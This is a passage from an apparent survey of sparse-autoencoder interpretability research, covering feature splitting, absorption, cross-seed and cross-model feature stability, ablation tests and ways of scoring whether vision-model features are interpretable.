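Some of the novel features may come from the random seed rather than the dictionary size, because two SAEs of equal size also learn partly different features. Stitching between equal-sized SAEs would show how many features differ because of the seed. The number may be small here, since ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds have learned very similar features.

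### Decomposing the atoms

To test whether features are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilds each atom as a sparse sum of "meta-atoms". For the SAE with 49,152 atoms, a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-atoms used about four of them per atom. The atom for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

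To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the meta-atoms in one atom and had it pick that atom's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-atoms also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with the most similar ordinary atoms and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Larger SAEs thus seem to contain many combinations of what smaller SAEs represent separately.

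However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, leaving 45% unexplained. Some of the meta-atoms in an atom are related topics rather than parts of the concept. The atom for rugby included a meta-atom for Ireland, and the atom for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities. Related topics can have similar directions even when neither is part of the other, so being able to write an atom as a sparse sum of meta-atoms does not prove that the model builds the concept from them.

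Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their evidence comes from two language models and does not include very large SAEs.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A is for Absorption* from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responds to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a lower-case l. They consider this harmless because anyone who finds both features can combine them.

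Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "animal" is active on 25% of tokens and "dog" on 5%, always together with "animal". Both have a strength of 1 when active, and their directions are perpendicular. If the SAE has one atom for each, the coefficients add up to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 on average. The SAE can lower this sum by pointing its second atom along "animal plus dog" and keeping the first atom inactive on dogs. The average is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, and the reconstruction is still exact. The first atom still points along "animal" and responds to cats and horses, but not to dogs.

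Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with these same frequencies. The SAE recovered all the true features when they were active independently, but learned the absorbed version when one was active only together with another. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead. The "short" atom's cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the other atom's, but the "short" feature was active about five times as strongly.

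According to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with dictionary size and sparsity. They caution that Chanin and colleagues' proof that absorption lowers the loss covers only one simple family of solutions, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. They also caution that the rates depend on directions Chanin and colleagues found by training classifiers on labelled words, which may not be the model's own units.

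*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general argument, deriving conditions that any dictionary with the lowest possible loss must meet, whatever data it describes. These conditions imply that no feature in such a dictionary is active only when another feature is. For example, an optimal dictionary could contain both "mammal" and "fish", which exclude each other, but not both "animal" and "mammal". As the dictionary grows, it divides the data more finely, until every direction in which some token lies has its own atom.

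A model that represented both "animal" and "mammal" would therefore still produce splitting, so splitting is not evidence that a model lacks hierarchies. It is also not evidence that the narrower features are real. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 atoms has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Dorrell's results are for an ideal dictionary with the sum penalty and no encoder, so a trained SAE can behave differently.

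### A golden retriever at two sizes

Choi and colleagues found a case of splitting in CLIP with ConSDL, their encoder-free method. They compared a dictionary of 3,072 atoms, four times the width of the activations, with one of 12,288 atoms, sixteen times the width. An atom for golden retrievers in the smaller dictionary matched six atoms in the larger one, with cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.75. The six atoms responded to things such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept the broad retriever atom almost unchanged at the larger size, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98.

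The six atoms had cosines of about 0.5 with each other. The average of six directions spaced this way has a cosine of 0.76 with each of them. The old retriever atom's cosines with the six were close to this value, so it pointed roughly along their average. All six new atoms therefore share a large component, and each is more like "retriever fur" or "retriever tail" than like fur or tails in general. This would be expected if the narrower atoms had absorbed the broad one.

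Besides having more atoms, the larger dictionary used about 128 active atoms per token, compared with about 32 in the smaller one, so it could describe each patch in more detail. ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms that are active together may also have made a broad retriever atom less likely to remain alongside related, narrower atoms.

Changing the dictionary learning method can have the same effect, even when the dictionary size stays the same. In dictionaries of 12,288 atoms, one ReLU atom for beer bottles matched five ConSDL atoms for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Choi and colleagues report that such one-to-many matches were common in all four models they studied, two of which were language models.

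### Real levels or arbitrary cuts

The retriever example fits two explanations. CLIP might represent a real hierarchy, in which the retriever is one unit and its tail and muzzle are smaller units. Or there may be no privileged level, and each dictionary size divides the same material more or less finely, much as Fodor thought a picture could be divided anywhere. The new atoms also mix parts of a retriever, such as its tail, with kinds of retriever, such as a puppy.

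Training many dictionaries of gradually increasing size, with several seeds for each, would help show whether the levels are real or the cuts between them are arbitrary. If the levels are real, the dictionary should stay nearly the same over a range of sizes and then split, and the splits should fall in the same places for every seed and method rather than shift from run to run. In a strict hierarchy, every narrow atom should belong to only one broader atom. Leask and colleagues found exceptions in GPT-2, where some atoms of a larger SAE resembled several atoms of a smaller one, a pattern that fits combinations like "blue square" better than a strict hierarchy.

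Another test is whether the tail feature is also active on the tails of setters and wolves, as a genuine unit should be, or only on retrievers, as an arbitrary slice of the retriever region would be. It would also help to know whether later layers of CLIP respond to the broad direction separately from the narrow ones.

*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence so far for hierarchical levels in a vision model. They trained a ReLU SAE with 12,288 atoms on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to a tree of concepts called WordNet, so for each feature they found the smallest WordNet category that included all the classes on which it was active. At layer 36, they found 90 features that were active on several classes and covered every ImageNet class in their category.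 These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. At layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones.

The 90 features are under 1% of the dictionary, and some of the categories are very small. ImageNet's only whales are the grey whale and the orca, so a feature has to cover just two classes to match that category. Olson and colleagues show that some of DINOv2's features match categories people use. But they used only one dictionary size, so their result doesn't show that a dictionary ten times larger would still have features matching these categories.

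Other researchers train several levels together instead of choosing one. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE trained to reconstruct each token with several numbers of active atoms, each a power of two. The atoms active at a low setting remain active at higher ones, so the codes run from coarse to fine. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a Matryoshka SAE to photographs of animals and plants from iNaturalist. Its five groups had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 atoms, the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. Features in later groups tended to respond to species more closely related to each other.

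This correlation shows that the data can fit sensibly into a hierarchy, but the hierarchy comes partly from the training. Nested training would make a Matryoshka SAE's first few atoms broad in any case, and the researchers chose the group sizes to match the taxonomy.

### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a different standard. They want the features to form a set of "atomic interpretable units", the basic terms in which someone explains a model's behaviour. In this framework, published in October 2026, "atomic" means only that the explanation does not divide the unit any further. They derive five requirements:

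- no two features represent the same concept;
- every concept has a feature;
- each feature represents only one concept;
- no feature is dead;
- few features are active on any input.

The requirements assume a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. If the dictionary has fewer atoms than the list has concepts, some concepts go missing or share a feature. If it has more, some atoms are dead or duplicate others. The requirements don't determine the right size, because "retriever" and "retriever tail" could each be an acceptable unit for a different explanation.

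Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, all on language models. They ranked the features of each SAE by their average share of the total activity. For each feature, they then counted the near-duplicates, meaning other atoms in the same dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to it. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. The top quarter was more redundant than average in 71.5% of the SAEs.

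The most active features were also slightly harder to interpret. A language model used a description of each feature to rank three texts by how strongly the feature responded to them. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE.

Near-duplicate features can be active on different inputs. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessive words such as "whose". Their atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active on the same word only 7 times. Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for cases where several features contribute nearly the same direction in different contexts. Sharding differs from absorption, in which a narrow feature takes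 over some of a broad feature's cases. It also makes units harder to count, because a dictionary with 65,000 atoms may have far fewer distinct directions.

These results may not carry over to vision models. The TopK dictionaries that Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained on DINOv2 contained no close duplicates, though they were small. If the results do carry over, they would complicate the finding that the most active features are the most stable across seeds, because a feature could recur in every run and still be one of several fragments of a single unit.

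### One dictionary for several vision models

If features reflect image content rather than the peculiarities of one model, different models should share them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Their universal SAE has a separate encoder and dictionary for each model, but all three models share a code space with 6,144 entries. Each entry corresponds to one atom in each dictionary.

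At each training step, they picked one of the models at random, encoded its tokens, and used the resulting code to reconstruct the tokens of all three models for the same images. The loss was the sum of the three reconstruction errors:

‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

Training therefore favors features that help reconstruct all three models, because they lower all three terms of the loss, whereas a feature that helps reconstruct only SigLIP lowers one. Part of the alignment comes from this loss. The code can also link different features that merely occur together. For example, a single entry could serve reasonably well for both a dog feature in one model and a fur feature in another. On new images, the codes reconstructed one model from another better than the baseline did, which shows that the models share information but not that they divide it into the same units.

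Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the three models. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all of them. This is a weak test, because a feature can be active equally often in two models but on different patches. They also measured how often a feature was active in all three models on the same input. On average, this shared activity made up 27% of a feature's activity in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the classifier. For the roughly 100 most important features, the share was between 50% and 80%.

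Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionaries with ordinary SAEs trained on each model alone. Only 23% of the atoms for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the classifier had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But two ordinary SAEs trained on DINOv2 from different seeds can also agree poorly, so we would need to compare such pairs to tell how much of the mismatch comes from joint training. The features most often active in all three models at once were also more likely to appear in the ordinary SAEs, which is better evidence that the models share them.

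The exceptions are also informative, because the loss discourages them. Some features were active only in DINOv2, such as those for lines converging in perspective, tilted views and ground sloping uphill. Others were specific to SigLIP and responded both to written text and to the thing it named. These differences are plausible, given that SigLIP was trained on captions and DINOv2 on different crops of the same picture. They suggest that at least part of a dictionary depends on how the model was trained.

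### Features while a model trains

The units can also change within one model as it learns. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted SAEs with 960 atoms to the class token at different layers and stages of training. They tracked each feature to another layer or stage in two ways. They searched the SAE fitted there for a feature that ranked the same images similarly, and they applied the original SAE to the activations there to see how similarly the same feature ranked the images.

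The layer where a feature was easiest to detect changed for many features. Most of these shifts happened early in training and were towards earlier layers. At most 4% of features moved to deeper layers at any point. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in the shallow layers. Among the classified features, the number specific to one ImageNet class rose from 70 of 825 after the first pass to 461 of 1,406 at the end.

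A dictionary of a half-trained model would thus contain quite different units from a dictionary of the finished one. The growth of class-specific features is unsurprising in a model trained on class labels, and it might not occur in DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Järve and colleagues trained the transformer from only one seed, so they could not tell whether another run would learn the same features. Some apparent changes may also come from the SAEs rather than the transformer, although applying the original SAE to the new activations reduces this risk.

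### Two networks with the same features

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) compares networks that had the same design and training data but different seeds. Such networks might learn the same features but look different when compared neuron by neuron, because each can mix the features differently. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other responds equally to n unrelated features, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n. For three features this is 0.58, even though both networks contain the shared feature. If an ideal method recovered the features from both networks, the match would be perfect.

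One study trained TopK SAEs separately on two copies of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and two copies of the convolutional network ResNet50. It then paired units across the two copies of each model by how strongly their activity correlated over 50,000 images. In the deep layers, SAE features matched better than neurons in both models. In the middle layers, they matched better in the transformer but worse in ResNet50, possibly because ResNet50's neurons there were already fairly clean and the SAE only added errors.

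Unlike the universal SAE, these SAEs had no shared loss, so the higher match did not come from training them to agree. The match supports the view that some features come from the task and the images rather than from a particular network. Longon and colleagues caution that they cannot observe the true features of either network, so the SAEs may have constructed similar representations rather than uncovered shared ones.

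Regression results were mixed. One copy's SAE features predicted the other copy's neurons better than the first copy's neurons did, but they predicted the other copy's SAE features less well than neurons predicted neurons. SAE features also predicted the activity of human visual areas better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. But a regression can combine thousands of features, so its success is weak evidence that each one is a unit. For the one-to-one matches, training two SAEs on the same copy from different seeds would help show how much of the remaining mismatch comes from the SAEs and how much from the networks.

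## What removing a feature does to the model

Matching features by the directions of their atoms ignores where the features are active. Suppose two SAEs trained with different seeds each have a fur atom, and the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.98. On a photograph of a rabbit, each fur feature is active on ten patches with a coefficient of 1, but the two features share only six of those patches. Removing "fur" from the model's activations will then change a partly different set of patches depending on which SAE is used.

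The formula 1 + r² − 2rcρ, introduced earlier, measures this discrepancy, which Li calls the layer error. The atom cosine c is 0.98, the features are equally strong, so r is 1, and the cosine ρ of their coefficients is 0.6, because they share six of ten patches. The layer error is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.82

so the two features' contributions differ by 82% of the first one's squared size. Counting patch by patch gives the same answer. Each of the six shared patches adds only 0.04 to the squared difference, because the atoms are nearly parallel. Each of the eight patches where only one feature is active adds 1. The total is 8.24, compared with 10 for the first feature's squared size.

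Making the second feature stronger or weaker would not reduce the layer error much. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², which is 0.65 here. To get the error below 0.25 at equal strength, the two fur features would have to share nine of their ten patches.

### Comparing two ablations

The layer error describes a change at one layer, but later layers could shrink or enlarge the difference before it reaches the output. Li therefore ablates a feature, lets the rest of the model run, and records the change δ in all the output tokens. Starting again from the original activations, Li ablates the feature's match from another seed and records the change δ′. The output error is

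ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passes the output test if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. A match that changes the output in the same way but half as strongly scores exactly 0.25 and just passes. A match with no effect scores 1. If the two changes are equally large, they can be at most 29 degrees apart.

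Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings on 4,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each one with its Hungarian match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The table shows the results on 500 other photographs. A match is strong if the cosine between the two features' atoms and the cosine between their encoder weights are both above 0.7.

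| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Strong matches, of 2,560 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Features that pass into all four other seeds, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

The shares of pairs that pass are therefore 12%, 41% and 70%. Li chose the bound of 0.25 before measuring these settings, and the order of the settings does not depend on it. With a bound of 0.5, the shares rise only to 16%, 46% and 75%. A second set of 500 photographs gave almost the same counts.

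The passes are concentrated in certain features. If every feature in a setting had the same independent chance of passing in each of the other four seeds, about 0, 19 and 153 features would pass in all four in the three settings. The actual numbers are 50, 211 and 368. Retraining therefore reliably reproduces the effects of some features in vision models, while many others have no counterpart with the same effect in most other runs.

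### What the controls rule out

Li first checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. In one copy, Li kept every atom but gave each feature another feature's encoder weights. The matched atoms still had a cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed, so identical directions are not enough to pass the test when the features respond to different patches.

Li also trained SAEs with atoms fixed at their random starting directions while the encoder learned. None of the 3,200 pairs into these SAEs passed in any setting. This control is weak because a random atom in 768 dimensions is rarely close to any learned one, and a pair with such a low cosine is very unlikely to pass. Another control kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, giving each feature the partner of another sampled feature. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so the test does not accept just any two learned features.

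The most demanding control replaced the real tokens with random vectors that had the same covariance, meaning the same spread and the same correlations between coordinates. Li trained SAEs on these vectors in two of the settings and looked for matches to the real features. No pair passed for SigLIP, and one of 2,560 passed for DINOv2 at half width. Covariance and the SAE's design are therefore not enough to reproduce the features that recur. The control does not include a comparison between two SAEs both trained on random vectors, and such SAEs could still agree with each other for reasons unrelated to images.

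### How often close directions mislead

The failure in the example of the two fur features is possible, but it seems to be uncommon when the encoder weights also agree. Among the pairs that met Li's rule for predicting a pass (a cosine of at least 0.96 for the atoms and 0.71 for the encoder weights), 4 of 255, 1 of 993 and 15 of 1,734 failed. The encoder weights determine where a feature is active, so checking them provides much of the information missing from the atoms.

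The layer error predicts the outcome better still. A rule that predicts a pair will pass if its layer error is at most 0.25, and fail otherwise, is wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs, compared with 57, 66 and 86 for the two cosines. Li devised this rule after seeing the first results, but it also did better on a new sample of features. It is much faster than the full test, which requires running the later layers. For DINOv2 at layer 6, the rule takes about 0.01 seconds per pair once the activations are available, while running the later layers takes about 1.1 seconds.

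Layer error cannot fully replace the full test. One pair from DINOv2 at half width had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on 250 photographs that Li had not used before. The later layers evidently respond strongly to the small difference between these two features. The opposite happened with a pair at layer 6, which had a layer error of 0.327 and an output error of 0.238, so it passed even though the features differed noticeably where Li edited them.

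### Why the settings differ

The settings in the table differ in several ways, so the results don't establish that features in deeper layers are more stable. Li started from a development setting, DINOv2 at layer 11 with 6,144 features, and derived the others by changing the layer, the vision model or the dictionary size. In the development setting, 1,038 pairs (41%) passed. Switching to SigLIP left this share almost unchanged, moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%, and halving the dictionary size raised it to 70%.

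However, Li used the same sparsity penalty throughout, so the number of active features per token also changed. The SAEs at layer 6 have by far the densest codes and the fewest strong matches. In language models, denser TopK codes also agree less across seeds, so the low share of strong matches at layer 6 may come from the density rather than the layer. Adjusting the penalty until all settings had equally dense codes would separate the two explanations.

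The number of later layers is probably not the main reason so few pairs passed at layer 6. An edit at layer 6 goes through six later layers, while an edit at layer 11 goes through only one, but four fifths of the pairs at layer 6 were already weak matches before any later layer ran, and none of those passed.

All five SAEs in a setting also learned from the same 4,000 photographs, and the DINOv2 SAEs trained on each token about 80 times. A feature could recur in every other seed because it fits this particular collection. Training each SAE on different photographs would be a harder test.

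### Replacing one feature with several

A feature might fail because the other SAE has split it into several features. Li tested this with the two kinds of replacement mentioned earlier. One adds features one at a time, up to eight, and the other fits a weighted sum of them all.

Neither method made many weak matches pass. Adding features one at a time made 0 of 2,048, 0 of 1,222 and 5 of 544 pass in the three settings, and the weighted sum made 2, 4 and 11 pass. For most weak matches, the first method added no features, because no single feature in the other SAE brought the total any closer.

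This seems to conflict with the finding in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable features of different runs share a subspace. But even when two sets of atoms span the same directions, a combination of one set may not replace an atom of the other, because an atom's contribution depends on its coefficients as well as its direction. In the earlier example of points on a circle, two dictionaries of four atoms, one rotated by 45 degrees, span the same plane and rebuild every point exactly, but the rotated atoms are active on different parts of the circle.

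In this example, replacing an atom with its nearest neighbour in the rotated dictionary gives a layer error of 0.93, and using both neighbours gives 0.86. Even the best weighted sum of all four rotated features gives 0.43, still above Li's bound. Yet removing all four features takes exactly the same thing out of each token, whichever dictionary they come from. Li's results are therefore compatible with shared subspaces, and ablating whole groups of features would be a better test for these subspaces. However, the evidence for them comes from language models, so vision models may not have them in the same form.

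The failed replacements count against a simple kind of split, in which a few features in the other SAE always add up to the missing one, but they do not rule out other kinds. If one SAE has a feature for "brown fur" and another has separate features for "brown" and "fur", the separate features are also active on brown walls and white rabbits. Removing them changes those patches too, so the replacement fails even though both SAEs describe a brown rabbit correctly.

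### Editing features to test an explanation

Researchers more often use interventions to check what a single feature means. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue that looking at the images that activate a feature yields only a hypothesis, which an experiment should then test. Their procedure has six steps:

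1. Encode a token and reconstruct it.
2. Record the reconstruction error.
3. Change the coefficients of the chosen features.
4. Decode the new code.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Compare the model's output for the original and edited tokens.

Because of the fifth step, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the token. Changing the coefficient of atom d from z to z′ therefore only adds (z′ − z)d to the token.

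In one example, researchers selected the wing of a blue jay in a photograph and found a CLIP feature that responded to blue feathers. Reducing this feature changed the predicted species from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another example, they trained a simple classifier to label each patch of a scene from its DINOv2 token. Suppressing a "sand" feature everywhere changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other patches kept their labels.

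Stevens and colleagues conclude that their features capture real causal relationships and are functionally independent of each other. The first claim holds for these examples in that the edits changed the predictions. But the evidence is mostly qualitative. They found the features by hand in an interactive tool and do not report how often an edit failed to have the predicted effect, so two successful examples are weak evidence about a dictionary of 24,576 features.

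The sand example is also weaker evidence for independence than it looks. Where a feature is already inactive, setting its coefficient to zero can affect a patch only through attention to other patches. Removing a feature that is active only on sand would therefore leave the sky's label unchanged even if the feature's atom mixed several properties. A more informative test would remove one property from a patch that also shows another, such as the colour of sand but not its texture, and check that only the removed property changes.

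*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) includes controls that such examples lack. Sharma trained an SAE on a network that classifies aircraft and suppressed eight hand-picked features. Sharma also suppressed random features and, to measure the damage from reconstruction alone, passed activations through the SAE without suppressing anything. Sharma concludes that the features are partly interpretable and relevant to the classes, but that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several features.

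One of the eight features responded most strongly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s. If suppressing it lowers the score for the 737, the feature could be detecting landing gear, the 737 or the combination, since the effect on the class score would look the same in each case.

### Turning the edit back into a picture

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a feature's coefficients on the patches where it is most active, run the model's last layer, and pass the result to a separately trained network that generates an image from patch tokens. Comparing images made with lower and higher coefficients should show what the feature controls. For example, judging from the photographs that activated it, one bird feature could have represented pale tail feathers, a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter,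 which favoured pale tail feathers.

A test on 1,000 features measured whether such edited images help to explain features in general. For each feature, a language model that accepts images had to decide which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. The test covered four image collections with both DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, for a total of eight settings. The language model already had photographs with high and low activation as examples. Adding the edited images improved its accuracy in seven settings by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, from starting accuracies between 67.9% and 73.5%. In the eighth setting, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The edited images add some information, but much less than the low-activation photographs did. The test left out features active on more than 0.1% of images, so the result may not hold for common features, which are the most likely to recur across seeds.

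Gu and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed the features as intended. For single patch features, the change went in the right direction only 64.4% of the time, so an image of a feature's supposed effect can be misleading. This figure reflects errors added by the drawing network as well as the quality of the features.

Edits to class-token features were more reliable, at 87.0%. These features summarize the whole image, and the drawing network cannot use the class token directly. Gu and colleagues therefore changed each feature through a weighted combination of the patch features to which it was most sensitive. The edits became more selective as they included more patch features, and with more than 32 they outperformed a more direct method. A property that looks like one unit in the class token can thus depend on dozens of patch features.

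### Why an effect does not identify a unit

An ablation can show that a direction affects the model's output, but many directions do. Suppose a later step scores a token x by taking its dot product with some weights w. Removing a feature that adds z times the atom d changes the score by −z(w · d). The change is zero only if d is perpendicular to w or the feature is inactive. Removing a compound atom, or an arbitrary mixture of two atoms, will therefore usually change the score too.

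An image patch of a brown rabbit might contain two units of fur and one of brown, which a later layer adds to get a rabbit score of 3. Removing fur lowers the score by 2, removing brown lowers it by 1, and removing the compound feature "brown fur" lowers it by 3. Each removal has the effect its feature's name suggests. These results don't show whether the model handles brown and fur separately, and all of them could recur under every seed.

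A large edit may also produce a token that doesn't correspond to any possible photograph. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that straight lines between DINOv2 tokens leave the region where real tokens lie, and subtracting an atom also moves a token along a straight line. Part of the change in the output could then be the model's response to an unusual input rather than to the absence of the removed feature.

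Evidence that the learned atoms are separate units would have to come from comparing them with alternatives. One could edit tokens by equal amounts along the atoms and along mixtures of them. If later layers use brown and fur separately, editing either atom should change some outputs and leave others alone, while editing a mixture should change both sets. If all mixtures had equally selective effects, as they would for evenly spread points on a circle, the learned atoms would have no special status in the model. Random features are too weak a comparison because they usually have nothing to do with what the patch shows.

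## Whether the features are interpretable parts of images

A feature can change a model's output without matching anything a person would recognize in the image. Early evidence suggested that SAE features could be interpretable. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier whose neurons in those layers other researchers had already described individually. Some SAE features detected curves that the curve-detecting neurons missed, which Gorton confirmed by presenting artificial curves of many orientations and sizes.

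The SAEs also split some mixed neurons into separate features. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE represented it mainly with one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. Another neuron, which responded most to boundaries with fur on one side, was split into a general boundary feature and one for furry boundaries only, which overlap as "brown" and "brown fur" do.

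Gorton offers these cases as examples, not as a systematic test. They are convincing because curves are easy to draw, so anyone can check the label against new pictures. Gorton also looked at images from ten levels of activation, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature look more selective than it is.

### Scoring a feature by the images it picks out

A dictionary with thousands of atoms needs an automatic measure of interpretability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues propose the monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate vision model, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

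Suppose two rabbit pictures activate a feature at 1 and 0.8, and a picture of a car activates it at 0.1. The rabbits have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the car. Multiplying the two activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the weighted average similarity is 0.77. The car has little effect on the average because the feature is barely active on it.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against people's preferences for 1,000 pairs of units, and it performed very well. They planned to release the data, including the 16 images that activate each unit most, so that others could test other measures. One weakness is that the score compares whole images. A grass feature might be active on the same kind of grass in pictures of a cow, a tent and a golfer, and still score poorly because the pictures have little else in common.

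### Kinds of feature in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues grouped the 32,000 features in their dictionary by the tasks they matter for. For each task, they trained a linear classifier or predictor on DINOv2's tokens and multiplied each feature's average activity by its effect on the output.

The 50 features most important for dividing a scene into labelled regions were all active along outlines, such as the edges of ears, towers and sea urchin spines. The features for estimating depth fell into three main families, one responding to converging lines, one to shadows and soft changes in light, and one to abrupt changes in texture. These families were identified by editing the images, for example by blurring away shadows while keeping the lines, and measuring which features changed. Some features responded to several kinds of edit.

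Many features do not represent the content of a patch. Three were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the image. One was active in every image, but only on the class token, and seems to identify that token. Hundreds were active only on the register tokens and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style.

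The off-object features, such as the one active everywhere except on a rabbit, were consistently among the three most important for several ImageNet classes. They disappeared when the researchers masked the object. A heatmap of the rabbit feature would suggest that the model recognizes the rabbit by the grass around it, but the feature depends on the rabbit being visible.

Outline features are closest to being parts of an image, since a contour covers a definite set of patches. Shadows and lighting are properties of a scene, and "left side of the frame" describes a position in the photograph rather than a property of any object in it. All of these features make sense to a person, so a feature can be interpretable without being part of an image. Some atoms may also be only half a unit, because an SAE whose coefficients cannot be negative needs two atoms to cover both ends of an axis. The nearly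 opposite pairs in this dictionary include atoms for vertical and horizontal lines, and for white and black shirts.

This inventory relies partly on names that researchers chose after looking at examples. The depth and off-object features are better supported than the rest because of the image edits. The dictionary also came from an archetypal SAE, and another method might have produced a different mix of feature types.

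### Predicting where a feature is active

A label is more credible if it lets someone predict the feature's activity on new images. Chiaburu and colleagues built an automatic version of this test for vision SAEs, adapting a method from language models:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Take the ten images that activate a feature most, and give a language model the captions and activations from five of them. It writes a one-sentence explanation.
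3. Give the model that explanation with the captions from the other five images and five random ones, and have it predict the activation of each square.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Shuffling the captions as a control gave an average score of −0.01, so the captions carry the information.

For a comparison with human judgement, 21 people did the same tasks for two features, one active on branches and one on water, and the analysis kept the answers of 16. Participants saw the images themselves, with activations reduced to three levels. Images that were easier for the language model also tended to be easier for people, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The evidence for this link is weak, because the interval is wide and the test covered only two features, both easy to name. The language model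 also did better than the people, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 on branches and 0.88 against 0.63 on water.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) treat predicting where a feature will be active on a new image and describing the feature accurately as separate abilities. They tested both in people, using SAE features from six vision transformers. Most participants named the features correctly but found it harder to predict where they would be active.

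Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 SAEs, each with 12,288 atoms, covering three SAE types, three vision models and three image collections. The table gives the range of average scores for each SAE type.

| SAE type | Active atoms per patch | Prediction score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
| TopK | about 2,440 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
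| MP-SAE | 100 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

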